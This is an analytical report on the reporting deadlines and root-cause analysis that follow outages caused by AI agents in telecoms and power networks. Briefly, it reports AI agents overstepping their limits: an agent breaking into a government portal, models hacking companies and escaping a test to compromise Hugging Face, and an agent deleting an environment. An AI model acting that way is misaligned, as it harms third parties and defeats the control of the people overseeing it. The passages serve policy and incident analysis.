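An operator with excellent logs still has to send its first report before anyone has studied them. Most reporting deadlines start when the operator learns of the outage, and the shortest is 30 minutes. Few of them depend on whether an AI agent was involved. ("What regulators have penalised after outages" covers the fines for missing them.)

### The first two hours in the United States

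The shortest deadlines are in the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications*, the US rules on reporting telecoms outages. A mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service. The FCC (2004) chose this threshold as a common measure for different kinds of network. An operator must also report a 30-minute failure of a mobile switching centre, which connects calls for a whole area, however many user-minutes it affects.

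The example outage totals 5.7 million user-minutes, far above the threshold of 900,000. With 60,000 users cut off, it passes the threshold after 15 minutes, but it isn't reportable until 03:00, when it has lasted 30 minutes. Most of the users are probably asleep, but the FCC counts everyone the outage could affect.

The FCC's count might differ from 60,000. When a switch fails, a mobile operator must multiply the number of disabled large cell sites by its average number of users per site. If the FCC treated the gateway as a switch, an operator with 3 million users and 5,000 sites would count 600 users for each site that lost service.

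The reports then fall due in this order:

1. Within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect 911 calls, the operator must tell the affected call centres by telephone and in writing. The notice must include the "best-known cause", if there is one.
2. Within 120 minutes of discovery, it must send the FCC a notification with a brief description of the problem.
3. Within two hours of first contacting the call centres, it must update them, and it must keep doing so until service is fully restored.
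4. Within 72 hours of discovery, it must send the FCC an initial report with all the relevant information it has.
5. Within 30 days of discovery, it must send a final report. Someone with authority to bind the company must swear that the report is true.

Companies that provide telephone service over the internet have more time to send the FCC their first notification. They have four hours if the outage affects 911 and 24 hours otherwise.

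The FCC's rules don't specify when an operator "discovers" an outage that software detected first. In the example, the routing agent's log recorded 60,000 users without service at 02:30, but an engineer might not see an alarm until 02:35. The rules could also mean that the time for reporting starts only once the outage has lasted 30 minutes. The safe course is to count from the first alarm and to make sure that agents pass on what they log.

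The version of the rules in force in August 2026 lists no change to the mobile deadlines since January 2024. The recent changes concern disasters. The FCC suspends ordinary outage filings while its disaster reporting system is active, as it restated in May 2026, but notices to 911 centres remain due. The FCC (2025) had already clarified the scope of that suspension. If an agent cut off a city during a hurricane, the 911 centres would hear about the outage, but the FCC might never receive an ordinary report on its cause.

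### Electricity outages in the United States

US electricity companies report to two bodies, which measure outages by lost power and customers affected rather than by user-minutes. Under the 2024 rules, companies had to file form DOE-417 with the Department of Energy within one hour for the worst events, such as the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes. They had six hours if more than 50,000 customers lost power for at least an hour. They then had to file an updated report within 72 hours.

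NERC's standard EOP-004-4 gave companies 24 hours to report an event, or until the end of the next business day if that was later. Reportable events included a 30-minute loss of the ability to monitor or control the grid from a staffed control centre. An agent could conceivably cause that without cutting off power to any customers.

If an agent's mistake had left 60,000 homes without power for 95 minutes, the company would have had six hours to tell the Department of Energy. But at an average of 1.2 kilowatts each, those homes use about 72 megawatts, which is below NERC's thresholds for lost demand of 300 megawatts for large companies and 200 for others.

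### The European deadlines

Under NIS2, an operator must report any "significant" incident to its national incident response team or regulator, including any that has caused or could cause severe disruption to its services. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) summarises the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

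NIS2 itself sets no number of users, so national rules matter. Loss of all service for 60,000 people would probably qualify.

Article 23 of NIS2 requires the operator to state in its early warning, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. An agent's own mistake is neither, but after 24 hours the operator may be unable to rule out that someone manipulated the agent. The operator must give the likely root cause in its final report.

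The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also gives critical entities in electricity 24 hours to report a significant disruption. In the UK, section 105K of the Communications Act requires providers to tell Ofcom about a significant compromise as soon as reasonably practicable, but sets no fixed number of hours.

### The AI Act's serious-incident report

The AI Act adds a report about the AI system itself, which the agent's provider must send to a national market surveillance authority. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies only to high-risk systems and only to a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

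- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has two days to report an irreversible disruption, ten to report a death and usually 15 for anything else.

#### Why "irreversible" excludes most outages

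Most outages are reversible because they end when engineers restore service. The European Commission's examples of irreversible disruptions include those that require rebuilding physical infrastructure, permanently destroy essential records, or disable a substation that would take years to replace. An outage that ends when engineers wake a gateway is not comparable, and even a national blackout lasting several days might not qualify. In the act, "irreversible" describes the disruption and not its consequences, so a missed emergency call would not make an outage irreversible, even if the harm could never be undone.

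A provider that still doesn't know after two days whether the disruption is irreversible should send an initial report, according to the Commission.

If the injured caller in the example needed hospital treatment, the outage could be a serious incident because of the harm to their health, even if that harm was reversible. The reporting deadline would then be 15 days. The Commission accepts indirect causes as long as the harm would probably not have happened without the incident.

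#### The exemption for companies that already report

Article 73(9) may remove most of this duty. If a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, it must report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission concludes that this exception covers AI in critical infrastructure generally, because NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive already require outage reports. A provider would still have to report a system that cuts power to low-income areas first, to use the Commission's example.

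That conclusion seems too broad. The exemption depends on the provider's own duties, and a supplier that only sells an agent may have none under NIS2. In the example, supplier B might be exempt because it runs the routing agent as a service, while supplier A might not be. The Commission's draft also explains at length when an outage reported under NIS2 counts as a serious incident, which would be largely pointless if such incidents were always exempt.

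#### When the duty starts

The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but left the start date of Article 73's reporting duty at 2 August 2026. In practice this delays the duty too, because there is nothing to report until the law classes a system as high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. In August 2026 the page still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft, a year after the act's deadline for issuing it.

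Once the duty applies, an operator that uses a high-risk agent must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the operator takes over the provider's reporting duties.

The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the agent in any way that could affect a later study of the cause. This could delay a fix that the provider wants to install the same morning. The provider can wake the gateway before telling the authorities, because that doesn't alter the agent.

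### A timeline for the example outage

Suppose the outage happens on 1 March 2028, the rules described above still apply, and an engineer sees the first alarm at 02:35. The table shows which reports each set of rules would require and when, counting from that alarm. No single operator would owe all of them.

| Latest time | Report | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 03:05 | First notice | Affected 911 centres | FCC |
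| 1 March, 04:35 | Notification | FCC | FCC |
| 1 March, 05:05 | First update, if the first notice went out at 03:05 | Affected 911 centres | FCC |
| 1 March, 08:35 | Form DOE-417, for a power cut of the same size | Department of Energy | US electricity |
| 2 March, 02:35 | Early warning | National response team or regulator | NIS2 |
| 3 March | None, because the disruption is reversible | Market surveillance authority | AI Act, two-day rule |
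| 4 March, 02:35 | Initial report | FCC | FCC |
| 4 March, 02:35 | Incident notification | National response team or regulator | NIS2 |
| 16 March | Report of serious harm to health, if the agent is high-risk and its provider isn't exempt | Market surveillance authority | AI Act, 15-day rule |
| 31 March | Final report, under oath | FCC | FCC |
| 4 April | Final report, if the notification went in on 4 March | National response team or regulator | NIS2 |

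The operator restores service at 04:05. If the engineer has spent the whole time on the repair, the first notice to the 911 centres is an hour overdue by then. Someone else on the night shift should have the job of reporting.

### Reporting a cause before anyone is sure

At 03:05 the engineer may know only that a gateway isn't responding. It could have failed, an attacker could have disabled it, or a colleague could have changed a setting. Someone has to compare the logs of two agents to find out that both were involved, and that may take days.

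The rules allow for this. The FCC expects the initial report to contain what the operator knows at the time, in good faith, and the final report to include anything that has changed. The EU AI Act also permits an incomplete first report. An operator could describe the cause of the example outage in stages:

- To the 911 centres, after 30 minutes: "Cause unknown. A gateway that carries mobile traffic is not responding."
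- In the early warning, after 24 hours: "An automated routing change came just before the outage. We have found no sign of an attack but have not ruled one out."
- After 72 hours: "Suspected cause: a routing agent sent traffic to a gateway that another agent had put to sleep. Both agents' logs support this. We have not yet compared them with the gateway's log."
- In the final report: "Confirmed cause: the conflict between two agents that we described on 4 March. The gateway's log matches the agents' logs."

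If the suspected cause turns out to be wrong, the final report should state the earlier explanation, withdraw it and give the evidence that changed the operator's mind. The operator should keep every version of the report. It should also avoid "AI error" and "human error" in early reports, because both labels assign blame before anyone has established the facts. If the operator still doesn't know the cause after 30 days, it should say so rather than swear to a guess.

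Companies that wait for certainty can report an incident too late. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government statistics portal. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Naming an AI agent early as a suspected cause has a legal effect. Under the AI Act, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused a serious incident. An operator that tells its regulator it suspects a high-risk agent should therefore tell the provider the same day.

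#### Whether the forms ask about AI

None of these outage rules requires an operator to say whether AI was involved. The FCC's rules list what goes in a notification and in a notice to 911 centres, and neither list mentions AI. NIS2 requires operators to report a root cause but not the type of software. The 2024 version of DOE-417 had boxes for causes including "unknown", "operator action(s)" and "other", but none for an AI system. The Commission's draft template for Article 73, by contrast, is only for incidents involving AI.

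An outage caused by an AI agent could appear in official statistics as a software fault, a configuration mistake or an operator's action. Regulators would then struggle to tell whether agents cause more outages than older automation or people do.

### India's AI incident database

India has gone furthest towards recording AI failures in telecoms separately. The work began at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body in the communications ministry. Avinash Agarwal, a TEC official, co-wrote *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which proposed a common set of database fields. Agarwal and Nene argued that existing databases lacked the detail and consistent structure needed to prevent repeat failures.

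Under TEC's draft, a report would give the AI application, the cause, the place, the sector and the severity of the harm. The draft emphasised learning over punishment, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. In April the Government of India (2026) made the database format an official telecoms standard, TEC 57090:2025. The government's notice standardises how to record an incident but doesn't require operators to report any.

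India is also promoting the idea abroad. A draft recommendation at the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, would set a similar format for cable networks, including failures of automated fault repair. India proposed a revision in June 2026.

#### The argument for changing telecoms law

India's telecoms rules give operators six hours to report a security incident, defined as an event that poses a risk to "telecom cyber security". Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that this definition leaves out many AI failures. An agent might slowly get worse at managing traffic, restart equipment at a busy hour, or give some districts poorer service than others. These failures involve no attacker and no leak of personal data, so nobody has to report them. Agarwal and Nene accept that India's general cyber-incident rules are broad enough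 to cover a complete outage.

Agarwal and Nene would define a telecoms AI incident to include disruption or degradation of service, misuse of network resources, biased or unpredictable results, and harm to people, property or the environment. Operators would have to report high-risk incidents to an existing body, such as TEC or the telecoms regulator. That body would keep an anonymised database and could penalise companies that failed to report. They also suggest testing the scheme in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial that Indian telecoms law already permits.

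Agarwal and Nene's criticism of the EU's "irreversible" test is fair, because the test excludes reversible failures, which operators could learn from with the least harm. But the proposed definition is too broad. "Unpredictable outcomes in automated processes" could describe much of what an agent does on an ordinary night, so the scheme would depend on a clear definition of high risk. Agarwal and Nene also acknowledge that there is little data on AI failures in Indian telecoms, which makes it hard to judge how much the current rules miss.

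### Whether AI incidents need their own reports

Calls for mandatory reporting in 2026 came mainly after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. They note that no US federal law clearly requires such reports. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. These state laws define incidents so narrowly that no break-in has yet clearly met the definitions.

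EU law is also disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report even the July incident.

These cases only weakly support a new duty on network operators. A break-in may stay secret unless the developer discloses it, but an outage that leaves 60,000 people without service is easy to notice, and the operator usually has to report it anyway. The existing network rules mainly leave out whether an agent caused the outage, and failures too small or too brief to reach a reporting threshold.

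Operators can reasonably object to duplicate reports. One failure at a European electricity company could already require reports under NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and, if personal data is affected, data protection law. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has also required suppliers to report severe security incidents affecting their digital products since September 2026. Adding a question about AI to an existing form would take very little time from the few people who understand the fault, much less than a separate report.

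Security is easier to manage. A detailed account of how an agent came to misroute traffic could help someone do it deliberately. To limit similar risks, the FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential and lets state agencies publish only anonymised figures that combine data from at least four providers. Outsiders therefore learn little, and in a country with three mobile operators, the same rule would prevent any figures from being published.

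Legal exposure is harder to resolve, because an operator that reports "our agent caused this" may give a claimant their best evidence. Under Article 23 of NIS2, notification doesn't in itself increase liability. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission likewise doesn't treat reports by developers of the most powerful general-purpose models as admissions of wrongdoing. Neither rule necessarily stops a claimant from relying on the facts in a report. Agarwal and Nene would go further and shield companies from liability if they report in good faith, but full immunity could leave the injured caller worse off. A narrower rule could protect only what an early report says about the provisional cause, so that operators lose nothing by naming a suspected agent.

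Regulators could get much of the benefit by requiring the final outage report to state whether software chose the action that caused the outage and whether a person approved it. An operator with a proper audit trail should be able to answer both questions by the time the report is due. Near misses would still go unreported, and a voluntary, anonymised database in India's format would suit them better than another reporting deadline.

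## Working out what caused the outage

The operator's final report has to give a cause, and any later dispute over fines or compensation will start from it. Most outages have several causes. To find them, investigators can use a counterfactual test, which asks of each event whether the outage would have happened without it. In practice this takes six steps:

1. Fix the timeline. Merge the logs of the agents, the gateways and the engineers' tools, and correct for clocks that disagree.
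2. List every action that changed the affected equipment before the outage began.
3. List the missing safeguards, meaning checks that the operator could have had in place but didn't.
4. For each item on the two lists, decide what would have happened instead.
5. Change that one item, keep everything else as it was, and ask whether users would still have lost service.
6. Ask the same question about how long the outage lasted.

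Step 4 is easy to skip. If the old gateway in the example outage was healthy, it would have kept carrying the traffic had the routing agent not moved it. But if the gateway was about to fail, users would have lost service anyway, and the agent's decision made little difference. The table assumes that the old gateway was healthy.

| Action or missing safeguard | If it had been otherwise | Did it cause the outage? |
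|---|---|---|
| The energy-saving agent put gateway 2 to sleep at 02:10 | Gateway 2 would have been awake at 02:30 and carried the traffic | Yes |
| The routing agent moved traffic to gateway 2 at 02:30 | The traffic would have stayed on a working gateway | Yes |
| Nothing checked one agent's actions against the other's | The check would have blocked the move or woken the gateway first | Yes |
| The routing agent relied on an inventory from midnight | It would have seen that gateway 2 was asleep | Probably |
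| Nothing reversed the move when calls began to fail | Users would have lost service for a few minutes | No, but it explains most of the 95 minutes |
| The engineer saw no alarm until 02:35 | Repairs could have started five minutes earlier | No, but it may have added five minutes |

Both agents' actions pass the test, although neither would have caused the outage alone. Either supplier can truthfully point this out, but its agent still counts as a cause.

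The operator can check the first three rows in a digital twin by replaying the recorded commands with one change each time, without rerunning the agents. The fourth row is harder to check because it depends on what the routing agent would have chosen with a current inventory. An agent's output varies, so the operator would have to run the agent many times. If it avoided gateway 2 in 97 runs out of 100, "probably" would be a fair answer.

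One of the two known weaknesses of the but-for test is that it counts too many things as causes. For example, the outage would not have happened if the operator had never bought the agents. Investigators therefore have to limit the causes they consider, usually to things that somebody could reasonably have done differently.

The test can also miss real causes. Suppose a maintenance script had shut down gateway 2 at 02:20 too. Either the script or the energy-saving agent's command would have kept the gateway off without the other, so the test would count neither as a cause, which is absurd. The remedy is to check whether the outage would still have occurred if neither action had happened.

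### Dividing the outage into shares

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, assigns a number to each party's contribution to the outage, which a list of causes doesn't do. The calculation adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and identifies which one completes the outage each time. A party's number is its average contribution over all the orders, regardless of when the parties actually acted.

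With only the energy-saving agent and the routing agent, there are two possible orders. In both, the agent that comes second completes the outage. Each agent comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a share of one half.

If the missing cross-check counts as a third party, there are six orders:

| Order | What completes the outage |
|---|---|
| Sleep, move, no check | No check |
| Sleep, no check, move | Move |
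| Move, sleep, no check | No check |
| Move, no check, sleep | Sleep |
| No check, sleep, move | Move |
| No check, move, sleep | Sleep |

The two agents and the missing check each complete the outage in two of the six possible orders, so each has a share of one third. Each agent's share has fallen from a half to a third, even though the events of the night are the same, because the two-party calculation treated the missing check as part of the background. Adding the midnight inventory as a fourth factor would reduce every share to a quarter.

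The operator's share also depends on how the causes are grouped. Suppose the operator was responsible for the old inventory as well as the missing check. It would then bear one half if each of the four factors counts separately, but one third if the count is by company, with supplier A, supplier B and the operator as the three parties. The suppliers' lawyers would prefer to count by factor and the operator's lawyers by company, and the formula doesn't determine which is right.

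The Shapley value does handle the case of the extra maintenance script. The outage required the routing agent's move, but either the energy-saving agent or the script was enough to turn the gateway off. Averaged over the six possible orders of the three causes, the routing agent's share is two thirds, and the energy-saving agent and the script have one sixth each, which is better than clearing them both.

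A party's causal share of the outage doesn't determine its legal liability. The calculation doesn't take fault into account, and the energy-saving agent did exactly what the operator had approved. A court also applies its own tests of causation ("Deciding who compensates users and businesses"), and a contract may cap what a supplier owes whatever its causal share. This table alone therefore wouldn't entitle the operator to recover a third of the damages from supplier A.

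### The AWS outage of October 2025

A similar collision between two pieces of older automation caused a real outage at AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes it in unusual detail. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software finds it through address records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses.

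One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list which equipment should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect independently of each other. On the night of 19 October this went wrong as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old plans.
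3. The delayed Enactor replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its check no longer meant anything, because it had made the check before the delays.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. DynamoDB's address record was left empty.
5. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

Like the routing agent in the example, the delayed Enactor acted on information that had been true when it was collected, without checking it again immediately before acting. A second check would probably have prevented the AWS outage.

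Attributing half the outage to each Enactor would be little use, because the two were copies of the same program and Amazon owned both. AWS instead named the "latent race condition" as the root cause, a hidden flaw whose effect depends on the order in which programs finish. That description identifies the design as what Amazon had to change. Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the flaw.

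The outage also shows why step 6 is worth doing. The collision started it but doesn't by itself explain why a fault of less than three hours became an outage of more than fourteen. The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers had traced it to the address records within 50 minutes. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 am, but other services had problems until 2:20 the next afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and engineers had no established procedure for restoring it. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because network settings had not yet reached new servers.

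### Using AI to find the agent at fault

In the example outage, 663 log entries separate the energy-saving agent's action from the routing agent's. Reading them by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the fault.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which were trying to answer questions using tools such as web browsers. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step at fault, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task. At best, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, when it saw the whole log at once, and the right step only 14.2% of the time, when it read the log one step at a time. Random guessing would find the right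 step about 12% of the time.

Later work has improved on this. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 failed runs with complete records, including what each agent had read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces backwards through records of handoffs between agents, so the model reads less irrelevant material.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
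|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 184 runs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 220 runs with complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same 220 runs, with the ability to replay them | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, the 184 runs of Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, 1,140 longer runs | 52% | 22–24% |

Some of the improvement comes from better models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which produced the 46.2%, found the right step in 28.3% of cases even with the simple whole-log method. It was also given the correct answer to each question, which a model might not have in a real investigation. The models tested on the longer runs were smaller and did not have the answers. Those runs averaged 156 steps, and a network's log for one night is much longer.

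Working out the cause depends heavily on the quality of the records. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the step at fault fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that nobody could reliably assign fault in at least 21% of the original Who&When cases, because those logs contain only what the agents wrote. An operator that doesn't record the midnight inventory would have the same problem.

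At these success rates, a tool can help an investigator decide which log to read first. It is poor evidence against a supplier.

#### How the benchmarks choose a culprit

The benchmarks also define "at fault" differently. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If putting the gateway to sleep was a mistake, the energy-saving agent is at fault under this rule only because its action at 02:10 came before the one at 02:30.

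Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If another agent had the job of catching a mistake, they don't count the mistake as decisive until that agent misses it. Under this rule, blame for the example outage would fall on the routing agent. If the operator had bought a supervising agent and it had overlooked the conflict, blame would fall on the supervising agent instead. Supplier A and supplier B could each hire an expert, cite a published benchmark and reach opposite conclusions from the same log.

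A larger data set doesn't solve this. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The labels are therefore reliable, but each failure has one planted error. The example outage has no single error of that kind.

### Audita and failures with several causes

Researchers at Duke University designed a system for failures with shared causes. In Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, agents sign every message and cite the earlier messages on which they acted. After an accident, the system works in four stages:

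1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident.
2. It looks for the smallest set of remaining actions that would have prevented the accident if they had been different. It treats a missing action as a possible cause if somebody had a duty to take it.
3. It gives each cause a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, and replays the events to confirm that removing the cause prevents the accident.
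4. It reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it breached that duty and whether the breach made a difference.

The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the sum of the number of actions in the set and the number of other facts that the calculation has to hold fixed. In the example outage, changing either agent's action alone would have prevented the failure, so each agent scores 1. With the extra maintenance script, the energy-saving agent and the script would each score 1/2, because both would have to change to prevent the failure. The scores are not shares and don't have to add up to 1. An operator that reported them to a regulator as percentages would wrongly say that each agent in the example outage was 100% responsible.

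Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. Audita's scores differed from the true ones by 0.159, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model asked to name a culprit. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with one that should have caught it.

They also simulated more than 1,000 robot accidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on these. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, while the language models named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

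These results make Audita look somewhat better than it is, because the "true" scores use the same definition of responsibility that Audita calculates. The Shapley value measures something different and scores lower for that reason. When Audita had only the ordinary logs of Who&When and could not replay the runs, it named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the language models it was compared with. All of the accident evidence is simulated, and no network operator took part.

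The design has a more serious problem with the example outage. Audita follows messages between agents, so it misses other ways one agent can affect another, such as a change in shared equipment. The two agents never exchanged a message, and only gateway 2 connected their actions. Unless the record included the gateway's status reports, the 02:10 command might be left out of the analysis.

The verdict also depends on which duties the operator wrote down beforehand. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Both agents in the example stayed within their standing approvals. If nobody had a recorded duty to check one against the other, Audita could clear everyone, including the operator that failed to assign the duty. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that result. Du and Chen describe the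 verdict as evidence for courts and regulators to consider, not as a division of legal liability.

#### Missed service levels in networks with several suppliers

Only one of these proposals was built for telecoms. *Hybrid Responsible AI-Stochastic Approach for SLA Compliance in Multivendor 6G Networks* (Figetakis and Hussein, 2026) deals with service-level agreements (SLAs), contract terms that promise a level of availability and set the credit due if the network misses it. The paper proposes a software layer that records every agent's observations and actions along with its supplier's name. When the service falls short, the software reports to the operator which agent and supplier were responsible.

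Their February 2026 paper reports tracing 99% of simulated violations to the responsible AI. In the simulation, several models had to sort 1,000 artificial data points, each with two features, into two classes, but no network was simulated. A "violation" was a wrong answer or one given with low confidence. When each model answers separately, it is easy to tell which one was wrong. The experiment didn't include the difficult case, in which two suppliers' agents each do their job but together cut off 60,000 people.

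### The outages of November 2026

Finding the cause is even harder when the public has already settled on one. In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States stopped flights nationwide and disrupted Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines, several large banks and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people suspected AI. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a less direct connection to AI than its headline suggests.

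AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in software, and companies were hurrying to patch them before attackers could use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches. A congressional official told the Washington Sun that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

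The evidence that rushed fixes caused the outages is plausible but thin. Much of it comes from the Washington Sun's report of what bank executives and the NSA told Congress, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, writes only that they "reportedly" made this link. The published accounts don't identify the patches that failed, so outsiders can't assess whether the outages would have happened without them.

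The halt to flights now seems to have had a different cause. On 13 November, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and flights did not resume for almost five hours. The contractor that runs the network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took several hours to find the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026).

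That contractor, L3Harris (2026), published its explanation on 30 November. According to Hanson's (2026) summary in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, L3Harris said that two types of router could not work together, that a recent change from copper wire to fibre on one circuit made this worse, and that messages then flooded the system. The account mentions neither AI nor a security patch. It also does not make clear whether the routers would have failed without the change to fibre.

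L3Harris has an interest in the answer, since it manages the network and has asked the router manufacturer for a software change. The finding may also not be final. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). For now, it is safest to say that November had several outages with at least two different explanations.

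### What "AI caused it" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three kinds of event, and the investigator has to look in a different place for each.

| What happened | Example | What to examine | Kind of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent chose and made the change | The routing agent moves traffic to a sleeping gateway | The agent's inputs, permissions and approvals | Caused by an AI agent |
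| AI wrote faulty code that ordinary software later ran | A script written by AI puts gateways to sleep every night and makes no exception for backups | The code, and who reviewed and tested it | Caused by older automation |
| People hurried because of something AI had found | Engineers install a security patch without testing it fully | The decision to skip tests, and the pressure behind it | Caused by people |

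Amazon's Kiro outage belongs in the first row if the agent deleted the environment as reported. The bank and NSA outages belong in the third row if the officials are right, unless AI also wrote the faulty patches.

AI can pass the counterfactual test in every row. If AI had not found the flaws, the banks would have had less reason to hurry, and the outages might not have happened. The programmers who left the flaws in the software years earlier also pass this test. The rows differ in who or what made the last decision that could have gone differently. In the third row that was a person or a company, and saying "AI caused it" would hide the decision that a regulator most needs to examine.

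That decision may still have been right. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves such a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". He was describing a poor approval process, and better testing might have prevented the outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed that the companies had failed. He compared the patches to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting it collapse. If a bank had tested for another week and attackers had used the flaw in the meantime, customers could have lost more than a day's access to their accounts. To judge whether the bank patched too soon, an investigator would need to know how likely that attack was, which the outage log can't show.

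## What regulators have penalised after outages

No regulator appears to have penalised an operator for an outage that an AI agent caused. The best guide to how one would react is how regulators have treated outages caused by people or older automation. They seldom fined operators for the original mistake. They mostly penalised them for failed emergency calls and poor preparation, and sometimes for late notices.

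### Changes that nobody checked

The outage most like one an AI agent might cause happened in Canada on 8 July 2022. Staff at Rogers, one of the country's largest operators, deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some of its routers passed on. The information flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, phone and internet service, and Rogers needed about a day to restore most of it.

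Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an outside review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which found that software had lowered the risk rating of the change that caused the outage. That change, the deletion of a filter, was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first change "High", but its algorithm lowered the rating after earlier successes, and by the sixth phase it was "Low". A low-risk change didn't need a laboratory test, extra scrutiny or approval from more senior staff. Xona Partners considered the "Low" rating contrary to industry norms, because deleting such a filter is risky however well the previous steps went.

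The algorithm determined how closely people reviewed the change, although it didn't make the change itself. A standing approval similarly affects how closely people review an agent's changes, as does a trust score like NGMN's, which also rewards past success. Five successful phases were weak evidence about the sixth because it did something different.

Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that would have rated the deletion high-risk. Xona Partners warned that the algorithm was complex and "could only be judged when put to the test". Its review also advised Rogers to keep auditing its automation tools in case their errors, or poor data, caused an outage. After that advice, a Canadian operator would struggle to argue that an automation error was unforeseeable.

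Rogers doesn't appear to have paid a fine. The CRTC accepted in a letter to the company that Rogers had addressed the cause of the outage (*Telecom*, 2024).

AT&T's nationwide outage of 22 February 2024 also began with an unchecked change. At 2:42 am an employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live mobile network. Within three minutes, other equipment had passed the error on and the network had entered "protect mode", an automatic response that disconnected every device to stop the fault from spreading. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911, according to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

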